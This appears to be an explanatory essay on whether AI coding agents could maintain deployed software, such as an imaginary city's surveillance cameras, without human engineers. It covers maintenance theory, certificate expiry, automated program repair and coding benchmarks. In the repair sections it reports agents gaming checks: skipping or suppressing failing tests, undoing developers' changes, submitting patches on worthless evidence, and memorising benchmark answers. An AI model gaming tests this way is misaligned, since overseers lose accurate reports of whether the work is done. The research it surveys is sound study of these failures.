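# Long-term software maintenance by AI agents without human engineers

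## What it means to maintain software without people

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program after its users have begun to rely on it. Faults missed before delivery turn up, the computers around the program change, and users ask for new features. People have always made these changes, but in the last few years language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write code, have begun to make some of them. It is an open question whether they could do all the maintenance of a working system alone for months or years.

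A government that runs surveillance or policing software depends on the technicians who maintain it, and they can refuse, quit or reveal what they know. If AI agents could do this work, the government would need the cooperation of fewer people.

### A city's cameras

An imaginary city has 4,000 street cameras. Its software collects the video, keeps it for thirty days and lets police operators search it by place and time. A few engineers maintain the software.

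The code sits in a repository, which stores the program's files and the history of every change to them. Engineers call each recorded change a commit. To run, the city's program also needs a library for decoding video that strangers wrote and publish for anyone to use. Outside code that a program needs to run is called a dependency.

An operator searches for footage from 2:30 a.m. on the night the clocks went back. That time occurred twice, but the search returns only the first clip. An engineer changes the search in a copy of the code so that it returns both clips. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her edits (her patch) into the main version and shows colleagues exactly which lines differ. Opening it also starts continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of the program after every change. A server builds the program with her edits and runs the test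 suite, a collection of small checks on whether the program still does what it should. One check might request a known minute from a known camera and compare the result with a stored picture. The tests pass, a colleague reads the patch and merges it, and the following week the team installs a new version, called a release, on the city's servers.

Two days later the court liaison office complains. Its export tool crashes when a search returns two clips instead of one. This is a regression, because the export worked before the code change. The test suite missed it because nobody had written a test for exporting a clip from the night of a clock change.

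### Four kinds of maintenance

ISO, the IEC and the IEEE jointly publish the international standard on software maintenance. The final draft of its third edition, *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), defines the four kinds of maintenance that textbooks usually list.

- Corrective maintenance repairs problems that someone has discovered, such as the missing half-past-two.
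- Adaptive maintenance keeps the software usable when its environment changes. The city's servers get a new operating system, and the camera software has to follow.
- Perfective maintenance improves the product for its users, or improves its speed or the ease of changing it later. A faster search counts, and so does a rewrite of a tangled file.
- Preventive maintenance removes a hidden fault before it shows up in the live system, for example a counter that will overflow in eighteen months.

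The draft also lists emergency and additive maintenance. Emergency maintenance is an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until a proper correction is ready. Additive maintenance adds new functions, sometimes large ones. If the city wanted its cameras to read number plates, a team might call that additive maintenance or a new project.

Nobody knows well how the work divides among the kinds of maintenance. *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a 2018 teaching page by Jeff Offutt of George Mason University, gives the usual textbook split: 50 percent perfective, 25 adaptive, 21 corrective and 4 preventive. Offutt says these numbers come from studies in the early 1980s and probably no longer hold, but are all anyone has. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) cites an older survey that puts the perfective share at about 65 percent. If these figures are roughly right,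 a machine that fixed every bug would do about a fifth of the work, and half or more would still be perfective changes, which somebody has to want before they can be made.

The standard's definition of maintenance excludes operating the software, which covers backup, recovery and system administration, because the people who run a system normally do those things. It uses a wider term, software sustainment, for supporting, maintaining and operating a system together. A city that wanted to keep its cameras running without technicians would need sustainment, because a machine that only edited code would not clear full disks or restore backups.

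### How much of the cost it takes

Research papers on AI coding agents often open with the claim that maintenance accounts for most of software's lifetime cost. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that maintain code, gives a share of 60 to 80 percent and cites the 1995 edition of Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) gives about 70 percent and cites Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics*, an article whose manuscript dates from 1983. Neither paper measured the share itself.

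Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, reported that about 70 percent of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance. Mukhija (2003), in *Estimating Software Maintenance*, reproduces figures that Boehm compiled in 1981 on the maintenance share at large organisations over ten years of a program's life. The lowest is 60 percent, for the telephone company General Telephone and Electronics. These figures are more than forty years old and describe software that companies wrote for mainframes and fixed by sending out tapes or technicians.

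The published figures also measure different things, so the rise in Koskinen's table from 67 percent in 1979 to over 90 percent in 2000 is not good evidence of steady growth. The 1979 figure is a share of total software costs. A 1981 figure of more than half is a share of staff time in 487 organisations. Two figures of 60 to 70 percent from around 1990 are shares of the operating budgets of computing departments, and the entries above 90 percent count "evolution" along with maintenance. Newer data would settle some of this, but Minkiewicz found very few recent studies on the topic outside work by the US Department of Defense, as reported in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, a study of a 2020 collection of project records.

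*Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), a post on Derek Jones's blog The Shape of Code, challenges the common belief that software costs more to maintain than to build. It combines two data sets on IBM mainframe programs and arrives at an average of 0.81 units of maintenance cost for each unit of development cost, which would make maintenance about 45 percent of the total. Jones attributes the belief to survivorship. Most programs are retired early, having cost little to maintain, while a few last a long time and cost a great deal, so anyone who looks at the programs in use today sees mostly the long-lived ones. He estimates that 79 percent of the applications under maintenance at any moment have already cost more to maintain than to build, and 51 percent have cost more than five times as much. The analysis assumes that a program costs the same to maintain every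 year, which Jones concedes is a weakness.

The dispute matters less here than it seems, because a city's camera network, a tax system or a power company's control software is the sort of program that lasts. "More than half" is a fair guess for these systems, and 70 percent is a long-standing one.

### The maintenance loop

Whatever it costs, maintenance follows the same steps each time. Engineers notice a problem, diagnose it, change the code, check the change, release it and watch the result, and then the next problem arrives. In the camera network, different people handle different steps.

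1. Someone notices. Often it is an operator who phones the help desk, or an administrator who sees a disk filling up. Sometimes the news comes from outside, as when the makers of the video library announce a security hole in it.
2. An engineer diagnoses. She reproduces the fault, reads the surrounding code and works out which other parts a change would affect. This is slow. Koskinen cites studies from the 1980s in which maintainers spent about half their time understanding the code they had to change.
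3. An engineer, usually the same one, edits the code.
4. A second engineer approves. Continuous integration has already run the tests by then, but the tests cover only what somebody once thought of, and the reviewer's job is to think of the rest. Had anyone on the team known how the court office used the export, this is where the crash would have come to light.
5. An administrator releases. This person holds the credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let someone install software on the live servers. In a careful organisation few people have them.
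6. An on-call engineer watches. If the new version fails at three in the morning, her phone rings, and she either repairs it or carries out a rollback, which returns the servers to the previous version.

All six depend on someone who decides what the software should do. The standard's list of tasks includes approval twice, once before the main technical work and again after a review of the modified system, and both times a person has to judge whether the change is the one the organisation wants. Some of these decisions are plainly political, such as whether to keep footage for thirty days or ninety. Many are tiny, such as whether a search for 2:30 a.m. should return both clips or ask the operator which one she means. The answer to that question wasn't in any of the city's documents, so the engineer asked a police sergeant.

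Written maintenance procedures tend to leave out the work of finding out what users want. IEEE's short overview *Software maintenance* describes a process in which a change request is entered in a tracking system, analyzed for impact, implemented and tested in isolation, and then merged into the main code through a controlled release. It calls a well-kept test suite a precondition for safe modification. That precondition is harder to meet without engineers, because someone also has to keep the tests consistent with what users want.

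### Coding agents and harnesses

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results in a loop. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. When the model's output contains a command, the harness runs it and feeds the result back as new text, which the model uses to produce its next step. The harness also limits which folders the model may change, which tools it has and how long it may go on. Whether an agent could install a release on the city's servers therefore depends partly on the model's skill and partly on whether somebody has given the harness the credentials.

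*SWE-CI* shows how much of the maintenance loop a harness can hand over to agents. Chen and colleagues took 100 pairs of earlier and later versions of code from real open-source projects, with the versions in each pair an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart. Two agents work forward from the earlier version. The architect reads the tests that the code does not yet pass, looks for the causes, and writes at most five requirements. The programmer then edits the code to meet them. The agents repeat this cycle up to twenty times, with no person in between.

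That covers diagnosis and editing, but the agents cannot do the rest of the loop. Their instructions forbid both of them to run the tests, which a separate system does, and neither may change the tests. They also never release the software or deal with failures once it is in use. Most importantly, the tests come from the later version of the project, so human developers had already decided what the software should become, and the agents' task is to get it there. A benchmark needs a fixed target, but an agent in charge of the camera network would have no later version to aim at.

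### What "unattended" can mean

People use words like "autonomous" and "unattended" for quite different arrangements. It helps to sort them by how often a person comes in.

- A human approves every change. The agent finds the clock fault, writes the patch and opens the pull request, and an engineer reads it before it goes any further.
- A human samples the changes. The agent merges its own patches when the tests pass, and an engineer reads one in twenty, or only those that touch the evidence export.
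- A human comes in only on failure. Nobody reads the code as a matter of routine. An engineer's number is on the wall, and when she gets the call she faces a system that she may not have looked at for months.
- No human takes part at all. For the whole period no person writes, reviews, approves or rescues a change. The police chief may still ask for a new feature in plain words, but nobody on the staff could build it or repair it.

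Only the last of these is unattended maintenance in the strict sense. The definition should also include a length of time, since plenty of software runs untouched over a long weekend and few people would consider that an achievement.

Most published evidence concerns the first two arrangements, and it is often hard to tell which of the two a study of agents in real projects describes. Rahman and colleagues followed code from merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. They classified Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex as human-supervised, because a developer directs them to a varying degree, and Cognition's agent Devin as fully autonomous. "Fully autonomous" here describes how Devin produces code, and people still worked on the projects. Across both groups, humans made 87.7 percent of the commits that later modified the agents' code.

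The account name on a pull request is also not a reliable sign of how autonomously the agent worked. In the three researchers' count, Copilot's own account opened 98 percent of the Copilot pull requests and Codex's own account opened none of the Codex ones, yet both agents belong to the supervised group. The researchers write that someone has to find a way to measure how autonomously each pull request was produced before they compare more agents to which developers delegate whole tasks.

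## Why deployed software stops working if nobody changes it

Software doesn't wear out, but it can stop working when the systems it relies on or the needs it serves change. If a city lost its engineers and left its camera software as it is, the instructions that find last night's footage would be the same in ten years. By then, the cameras, clocks, servers and outside services those instructions rely on would have changed, and so would the needs of the police and the courts.

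### Lehman's laws and ageing software

The best-known account of the problem is Lehman's eight "laws of software evolution", which his *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* traces to a 1968 study of programming at IBM. The laws cover only what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world, such as running a payroll or a camera network. *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) contrasts these with S-type programs, which a programmer can derive from a complete specification and prove correct. A routine that sorts a list of numbers is close to S-type and, unlike a payroll program, doesn't need updating when tax rules change.

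Under Lehman's first law, maintainers must keep adapting a program that people use, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Under the second, its complexity grows as they change it, unless they work to limit it. Under the seventh, users will think its quality is falling unless maintainers adapt it to changes in its surroundings. Lehman's explanation is that programmers cannot foresee everything a program will meet, so they build in assumptions, many of them without noticing. The camera software might assume that the clocks go back on the last Sunday of October. All the assumptions may be true when the program is delivered, but more of them become false as the world changes, and nobody can predict what the program will do when it relies on a false one.

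Lehman admitted that he had little data, at best some twenty data points from about five systems, and that he chose the word "law" partly by intuition. Later empirical work largely supported him, according to *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis*, though most of it covered closed-source software and often only one or a few systems. Open-source projects fit the laws less well. Godfrey and German point to studies that cast doubt on the third, fourth and fifth laws, which describe a steady, self-regulating pace of work and releases of similar size, and the open-source data in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) are mostly inconsistent with the third.

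The evidence for the second law is mixed. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) cites a redesign of the Mozilla web browser that loosened the links between its parts, which then stayed loose as the program grew. This is a weak counterexample because the law makes an exception for work such as redesigns. That exception also makes the law hard to refute.

Lehman's first law has held up best, but its phrase "less satisfactory" is vague. It covers both programs that have stopped working and programs that people no longer like. David Parnas described both in his 1994 talk *Software Aging*. He wrote that the first software product he built, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would use it.

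Parnas called this kind of ageing "lack of movement". The other kind, "ignorant surgery", happens when people who do not understand the original design change the code. After enough such changes, nobody understands it. He mentioned systems in which each corrected error introduced more than one new error on average, and old products with over 2,000 known bugs that nobody had repaired. Frequent changes alone therefore do not prevent ageing. Parnas distinguished both kinds from the slowdown of programs that fail to release memory they no longer need, which a regular clean-up can fix.

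### Certificates

Most outside changes come without warning, but a certificate contains its expiry date. A certificate is a small signed file that a server uses to prove its identity to browsers and other programs. After the expiry date, these programs refuse to connect, even though the server itself runs as well as before.

At 17:56 UTC on 27 July 2026, a certificate expired at the software company Lucidworks, where staff renewed it by hand and nobody had replaced it in time. Connections to the company's platform failed until engineers installed a new certificate, and the company closed the incident at 19:24 (Lucidworks, *SaaS Platform User Interface and Signals Beacon Disruption*, 2026). Another expired certificate caused a six-hour outage of the service that Australian parliamentarians use to follow the Senate (iTnews, *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage*).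 In a far larger failure in 2018, the 4G network of the British phone company O2, which had 25 million customers, went down for nearly 24 hours. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the certificate was inside software from O2's supplier, Ericsson, where it is harder to check than on a company's own website. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organisations had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year, though DigiCert sells certificates and so has a reason to publish such numbers.

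Certificate renewals are also becoming much more frequent. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for the public web, cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* lower the limit to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029, when a server that needed one renewal a year under the 398-day limit will need eight.

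The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers voting for this schedule, none against and five abstaining. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. Supporters mainly argued that the facts in a certificate go out of date and that the existing ways of cancelling a bad certificate early are unreliable. They also expected the change to spread automatic renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives the same motive for the 90-day certificates it has offered since 2015, which were meant to encourage automation while still allowing people to renew by hand. Let's Encrypt will reduce the lifetime to 45 days by February 2028.

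A simple program can renew website certificates on a timer without a language model, but somebody has to notice when renewal fails. In a 2026 incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, an organisation describes how automatic renewal failed while a new setup kept its sites online with the old certificates. The system restarted every day, tried again and logged an error, but none of the errors triggered an alarm because the monitoring was misconfigured. Before the new setup, the failure would have taken the sites down and triggered an alert. The report lists a monthly review among the things that went well.

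### Other changes that come from outside

Other companies' decisions can break a program too. An interface is the set of requests that one program can send to another, and the company that owns it can withdraw it. When Twitter ended free access to its interface in 2023, many small programs that read or posted messages through it stopped working. When US phone companies switched off their 3G networks in 2022, older alarm systems and cars that relied on them lost their connection.

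The end of support for an operating system affects software more gradually. When Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, computers running it kept working, but the regular security fixes stopped. Over the following years, the makers of browsers, drivers and libraries also drop support for the old system, until its owner cannot update any of the software without replacing the whole system.

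A program already running on a server has its own copies of its libraries, so it is unaffected if the originals change or disappear, but rebuilding it may fail. In March 2016 a developer removed an eleven-line JavaScript library called left-pad from the public registry, and builds failed at companies that did not know they depended on it. *There and Back Again* (Tufano et al., 2017) tried to compile the past states of 100 Java projects and found that, on average, 38 percent of a project's states compiled. Most failures occurred because the build could no longer obtain the right dependencies. Some of those states had probably never compiled, so the figure exaggerates the decay, but it still shows the risk of freezing a program and rebuilding it later.

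A library can also change while keeping its name. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that moved from version 8.1.0 of the file-finding library glob to version 10.3.3. The project's code called the function glob.sync, which the new version offered as globSync, so a person had to edit the code before it would work. The project could have stayed on the old version for a long time, but owners usually lose that option when a security fix appears only in the new one.

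Hardware breaks, and shops stop selling the old model. Sims reports in *Thousands of council CCTV cameras “out of action” due to technical faults* that English councils' cameras had over 11,000 faults in 2025 and that about one camera in four failed at some point in the year. These figures suggest how often cameras in a network would fail. A company that sells connectivity did the study from official figures, and most of the faults were technical rather than damage. A replacement camera may compress its video in a newer format that the old decoding library cannot read, so the software has to change too. Data can also outgrow an unchanged format. In the autumn of 2020, Public Health England left nearly 16,000 positive coronavirus tests out of its daily figures because files from laboratories had become too large for its system to load.

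Some bugs are in the code from the start but cause failures only when a certain date arrives or a counter fills up. Many programs store the time as a count of seconds since 1 January 1970, in a space that will be full on 19 January 2038, after which the date will jump back to 1901. GPS satellites number the weeks and start again at zero every 1,024 weeks. The reset in April 2019 took down the New York City wireless network that served police number-plate readers and some traffic lights, because the city's equipment was not ready for it. The Boeing 787's electrical system had a counter that filled up after 248 days of continuous power and could then shut down the generators, so in 2015 the American aviation regulator ordered airlines to switch the power off and on before that point.

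When a vulnerability is disclosed, the affected program keeps running but becomes dangerous to use. The hole in Log4j, a Java library that records what programs do, had existed since 2013, but attackers learned of it in December 2021. An unpatched system can appear to work normally for months. The section on security holes covers what attackers do in that time.

### One year in the camera network

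Some of these changes are forced, meaning that without them the system would stop doing what it does now or could continue only at a risk its owner will not accept. Others, including perfective changes such as a nicer map, are optional. A city that gave up perfective changes might save half the maintenance work, if the old textbook split between types of maintenance still holds.

The following list is an invented example for the imaginary city. It covers the year from April 2027, when the 100-day limit on certificates will apply. The second column assumes the system is connected to the internet. The third assumes the city has frozen the software and moved it to a network with no outside connection.

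| Forced change | Online | Frozen on a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates expire | Renew each at least four times | Renew rarely, because the city issues its own and chooses the lifetime |
| Map company withdraws its old interface | Rewrite the map screen | None, because the map is a stored copy that slowly goes out of date |
| Operating system reaches end of support | Move every server to a new version and retest | None while the old servers last |
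| Security hole in the video library | Install the fixed version and adapt the code to it | Optional, though anyone who gets inside can still use the hole |
| Cameras fail and the old model is gone | Adapt the software to the new model | The same |
| Parliament abolishes the clock change | Install new time-zone data | The same, with the data carried in by hand |
| Court accepts only a new file format | Rewrite the export | The same |
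| A counter in the recorder fills up | Repair it or restart in time | The same |

Isolation removes or greatly reduces the problems in the first four rows. The 47-day schedule does not apply to a closed network, because the Forum's rules cover only certificates for servers that people can reach through the internet. But the city's own certificates also expire. Public rules let the root certificates at the top of the system last from about 8 to 25 years, and a city that copied them would leave whoever ran the network in the 2040s to deal with the failure when its root certificate expired.

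The changes in the lower four rows come from broken equipment, the law, the courts and the program itself, so cutting a cable would not prevent them. At the rate in English councils, about a thousand of the city's 4,000 cameras would fail at some point in the year. The city can reduce the effect of these changes without touching the code. It can stockpile spare cameras, show all times in a single standard that never shifts, and have a clerk convert each video for the court. Lehman described how users make up for a system's shortcomings with manual work. A frozen system therefore needs fewer programmers but more clerks, which does not suit a government that wants to depend on fewer people, though clerks are easier to replace.

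### Systems that have run for decades

Could the city accept all this and freeze the system for twenty years? Parnas opened his talk with an imaginary critic who thinks the idea of ageing software is nonsense, because a program is mathematics and mathematics does not decay. Parnas called this point true but not really relevant. However, some real systems support the critic's view.

In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a Defense Department system that coordinated the operations of the country's nuclear forces. It ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. It still worked, though the auditors complained that spare parts were hard to find. Its job had barely changed in forty years, its network was closed, and the department had kept people who knew how to repair it. A camera network can also be closed,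 but keeping its job the same would be harder, because courts and police forces change their requirements more often than nuclear commanders need a new message format.

The computers on the Voyager 1 spacecraft, launched in 1977, are about as isolated as computers can be. In November 2023 the spacecraft began to transmit nonsense, and engineers traced the fault to a failed memory chip. Because they could not replace the chip, in 2024 they moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, using documents that were decades old. Voyager 1 has run far longer than anyone planned, but it has had a team on the ground throughout.

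IBM's mainframes are the strongest evidence that unchanged programs can keep working. Many programs from the 1960s still run on current machines because IBM's engineers designed each generation to accept the old instructions. For other machines, an emulator, a program that imitates an obsolete computer on a modern one, can keep old programs running, and one could have solved Parnas's problem with the missing Bendix. In both cases, the program can stay the same because somebody else maintains the hardware or emulator beneath it. A city could leave its software unchanged as long as it could still buy that layer from outside.

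These examples are also weak evidence of how likely a frozen system is to last, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that failed in their sixth year and were thrown away. I would guess that a frozen camera network would work well for several years, perhaps ten with plenty of spare parts, and then fail in a way that needs someone who understands the system, when nobody has worked on it for a decade.

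## How AI agents find and fix bugs

Programs keep their original bugs until someone fixes them, and changes introduce new ones. Researchers have worked on automated program repair since the late 2000s, and they divide the job into five steps. A tool first reproduces the fault by finding an input that makes the program fail every time. It then locates the faulty code, often by comparing the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. Next, it generates candidate patches, checks each against the test suite and picks one that passes. For the city's clock fault, the operator's search for 2:30 a.m. would be the first step.

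The hardest step in fixing a bug is often the first, which is reproducing it. *SoK* (2026), a study of how bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, get from discovery to repair, found that the median merged fix changes five lines in one file. Edits of that size suit an automatic tool, but the tool also needs a small program that triggers the bug, and many bug reports don't include one. Reports of data races, which occur only when two parts of a program access the same memory at the wrong moment, almost never do. A camera recorder that lost footage whenever two cameras reconnected at the same instant would have this type of bug.

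### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The best-known early tool, GenProg, worked by trial and error. It made many variants of a program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same code, ran the tests on each, and bred new variants from the ones that did best. It stopped when a variant passed every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The programs had over five million lines in total, and GenProg needed no formal description of what they should do, according to the project's web page, *Evolutionary Program Repair*.

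Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the patches did not produce the right outputs even on the tests, because of errors in the setup that ran them. In one case, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was used in checking its own test results (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and amounted to deleting a feature. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three tools.

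A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, for instance by deleting a feature that no test checks. Researchers call this patch overfitting. If the city's export crashes on two clips, and the only test checks that it doesn't crash, a patch that makes the export do nothing will pass. In experiments that Wu and colleagues review, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A wider search could lower the number of bugs a tool fixed correctly, because the tool found a wrong patch first and stopped. Novice programmers also write patches that overfit.

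Facebook announced two repair tools for its own code in 2018. Getafix learned common fixes from past changes by the company's engineers. SapFix drafted patches for crashes that automatic testing had found in the company's apps, sometimes by undoing the change that caused the crash, and an engineer had to approve each patch. Language models made such catalogues of fixes less important, because a model trained on a great deal of code can write a patch for a bug that fits no known pattern, though the patch still has to pass the same sort of tests.

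### One repair, from failing test to merged patch

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes test failures at Meta. Its underlying model, a version of Llama, is old by now, but newer systems go through much the same stages, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. **A bot notices a failing test.** It collects the error message and the stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program failed, and searches recent changes for the one that broke the test. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass and fail on identical code, and a flaky test can send the agent after a bug that does not exist. A fault that no test covers, like the city's missing clip, never reaches the agent.
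2. **The agent looks for the cause.** It has fifteen tools for reading files, searching code, editing and running tests, and it issues one command at a time. The stack trace gives the place where the program stopped, which may be far from the mistake. An agent could easily patch the city's export when the trouble began in the search.
3. **The agent edits the code.** A separate model writes the change as a block of old code and a block to replace it. Meta's team chose this format because the usual one requires line numbers, and the models invented lines that did not exist. A well-formed edit can still hide the symptom and leave the cause.
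4. **The agent runs the tests, reads the results and tries again.** This matters a great deal. On 123 real failures that people had already repaired, the agent solved 28.5 percent without any feedback and 43.9 percent when it could see test results. But a passing test may have nothing to do with the bug.
5. **A second model judges the patch.** Its job is to discard patches that pass the tests in a way engineers would not accept. Engineers had labelled 244 of the agent's patches to calibrate it, and found only 57 acceptable. When the judge rejects a patch it is right about 87 percent of the time, so it also throws away some good work.
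6. **An engineer reviews the patch.** This is usually the author of the test or of the change that broke it, who can accept, alter or reject the patch. Meta's engineers complained that it was often difficult to find an expert reviewer for the agent's changes.

Over three months, engineers reviewed 80 percent of the agent's published fixes and merged about a quarter of all those published. Without human engineers, there is no sixth stage, and the fifth stage is the last check.

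The trouble at stage four persists with much stronger models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks, recorded every check the agent made after its first edit, and replayed each check on the original, faulty code. Of the passing checks they could compare this way, 46 percent also passed on the faulty code, so they could not show that the bug was gone. In nearly a quarter of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch with no better evidence than such checks.

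In another set of runs, the harness told the agent whenever its check had also passed on the faulty code. Of these runs, 13.6 percent ended on worthless evidence, compared with 21.4 percent of runs with only a general reminder to be careful. The agent fixed about two thirds of the bugs in every arrangement, so the feedback gave better grounds for trusting a patch but did not produce better patches. That has some value for a system with no reviewer, which must decide for itself when a repair is good enough to release.

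### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench

Most public claims about how well agents fix bugs rest on SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each task comes from a real, resolved problem report in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting scores on it when they released models.

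In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives flawed tasks as one of two reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task's tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

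The other reason was that the models had been trained on the answers, since the projects are public and their code ends up in training data. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and of the human fix, including exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software.

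About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84 percent, so by early 2026 there was little room left to raise scores without passing flawed tasks.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation as well in July 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject good repairs, as in the earlier benchmark, and others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. If 30 percent are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

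The 57-point rise in SWE-bench Pro scores over those eight months almost certainly reflects real progress, because the same faulty tasks were in the benchmark at the beginning and end, and OpenAI found less leakage of answers there than in the older set. Agents can now usually turn a clear bug report into a patch that passes tests they have not seen. However, a person noticed each of these bugs, described it and decided that it was worth fixing, and other people built the environment in which the tests run. Each task also ends after one patch, while the city's agent would have to work for years on code that includes its earlier patches.

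### What people do with the patches

Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 agent patches alongside human ones, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, all of which their projects had merged. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the agent patches that had passed the hidden tests. Their complaints ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or did not solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest of them dates from late 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower today. Poor style might also matter less where no engineer reads the code, though the agent would have to read it again before the next repair.

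Google has published the largest set of figures on everyday use of bug-fixing agents. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which looks for a repair when a developer's proposed change fails a test. It has up to thirty minutes, and the developer can apply or ignore the result.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
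| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix that passed | 421,818 | 54% |
| It posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| A developer opened it | 65,069 | 22% |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied fewer than one in ten of the posted fixes, but this is a poor measure of quality because they never opened most of the fixes. Some fixes arrived after the developer had already started on the repair. A separate trial is a better guide. Three experienced developers reviewed the agent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures and judged 131 (67 percent) correct. They did not own the code, so they may have accepted some wrong fixes or rejected some correct ones. If Google had merged the fixes automatically, about a third would have been wrong or not quite right.

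Some of FlowAgent's bad fixes would be especially harmful without a reviewer. It sometimes made a test failure go away by marking the test to be skipped, wrapping the check in code that suppressed the error, or undoing the developer's change. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to catch such fixes because instructions in the prompt had not been enough.

FlowAgent also skips any change that an automated tool wrote. Google did this to focus on changes whose authors could use the help, but in a city without engineers every change would come from an automated tool. The 67 percent therefore comes only from human-written changes, each with an author available who knew what it was for.

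A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,105 agent-written changes meant to speed up open-source programs. Projects merged 57 percent of them. In 306 cases, the person who ran the agent also merged its work. Two thirds of those merges took less than an hour, and 97 percent of these quick merges contain no human-written text. When the researchers reran a set of rejected changes, most of the claimed speed gains did not appear.

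Tools that find bugs also need repairs. Fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes, stops when the program no longer builds in the fuzzing system. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) describes an automated workflow for repairing such builds. Maintainers merged its patches in 29 cases across 28 projects, and three of those builds had been broken for more than a year. A person checked every patch before it went to the maintainers.

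### When the tests are the only instructions

When a test fails, either the program or the test can be wrong. FlowAgent's instructions to the model therefore include changing a test's expected values as a possible repair. This is reasonable when the developer is present, because she knows which behavior she intended. Without her, an agent that is allowed to edit tests can make almost any patch pass, while one that is not, like those in the SWE-CI benchmark, has to make the program pass even tests that are out of date or were wrong from the start.

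The specification problem is that most software lacks a complete description of what it should do, and has only fragments scattered across documents, tests and people's memories. The city's tests passed both before and after the clock repair, so the engineer needed the sergeant to tell her which behavior was right.

One solution is to have a model write the missing tests from the bug report, but a model that misreads the report may make the same mistake in the test and in the patch. In a study of 449 tasks that Wu and colleagues review, 22 percent of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed such tests failed the hidden tests, as did 33 percent of the GPT-4o patches. Letting the models revise their patches against the generated tests raised both failure rates slightly. Generated tests can also be too strict. In another experiment, using them to filter patches discarded four fifths of the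 patches that would have passed the benchmark. Newer models still write overly strict tests. Xu and Wu found that 27 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol checks that detected a bug would also have rejected the developers' own fix.

Google researchers tried a similar approach in *Abstain and Validate* (2025). One model call describes what a proper fix should do, and a second judges the patch against that description. The researchers warn that the description may be wrong.

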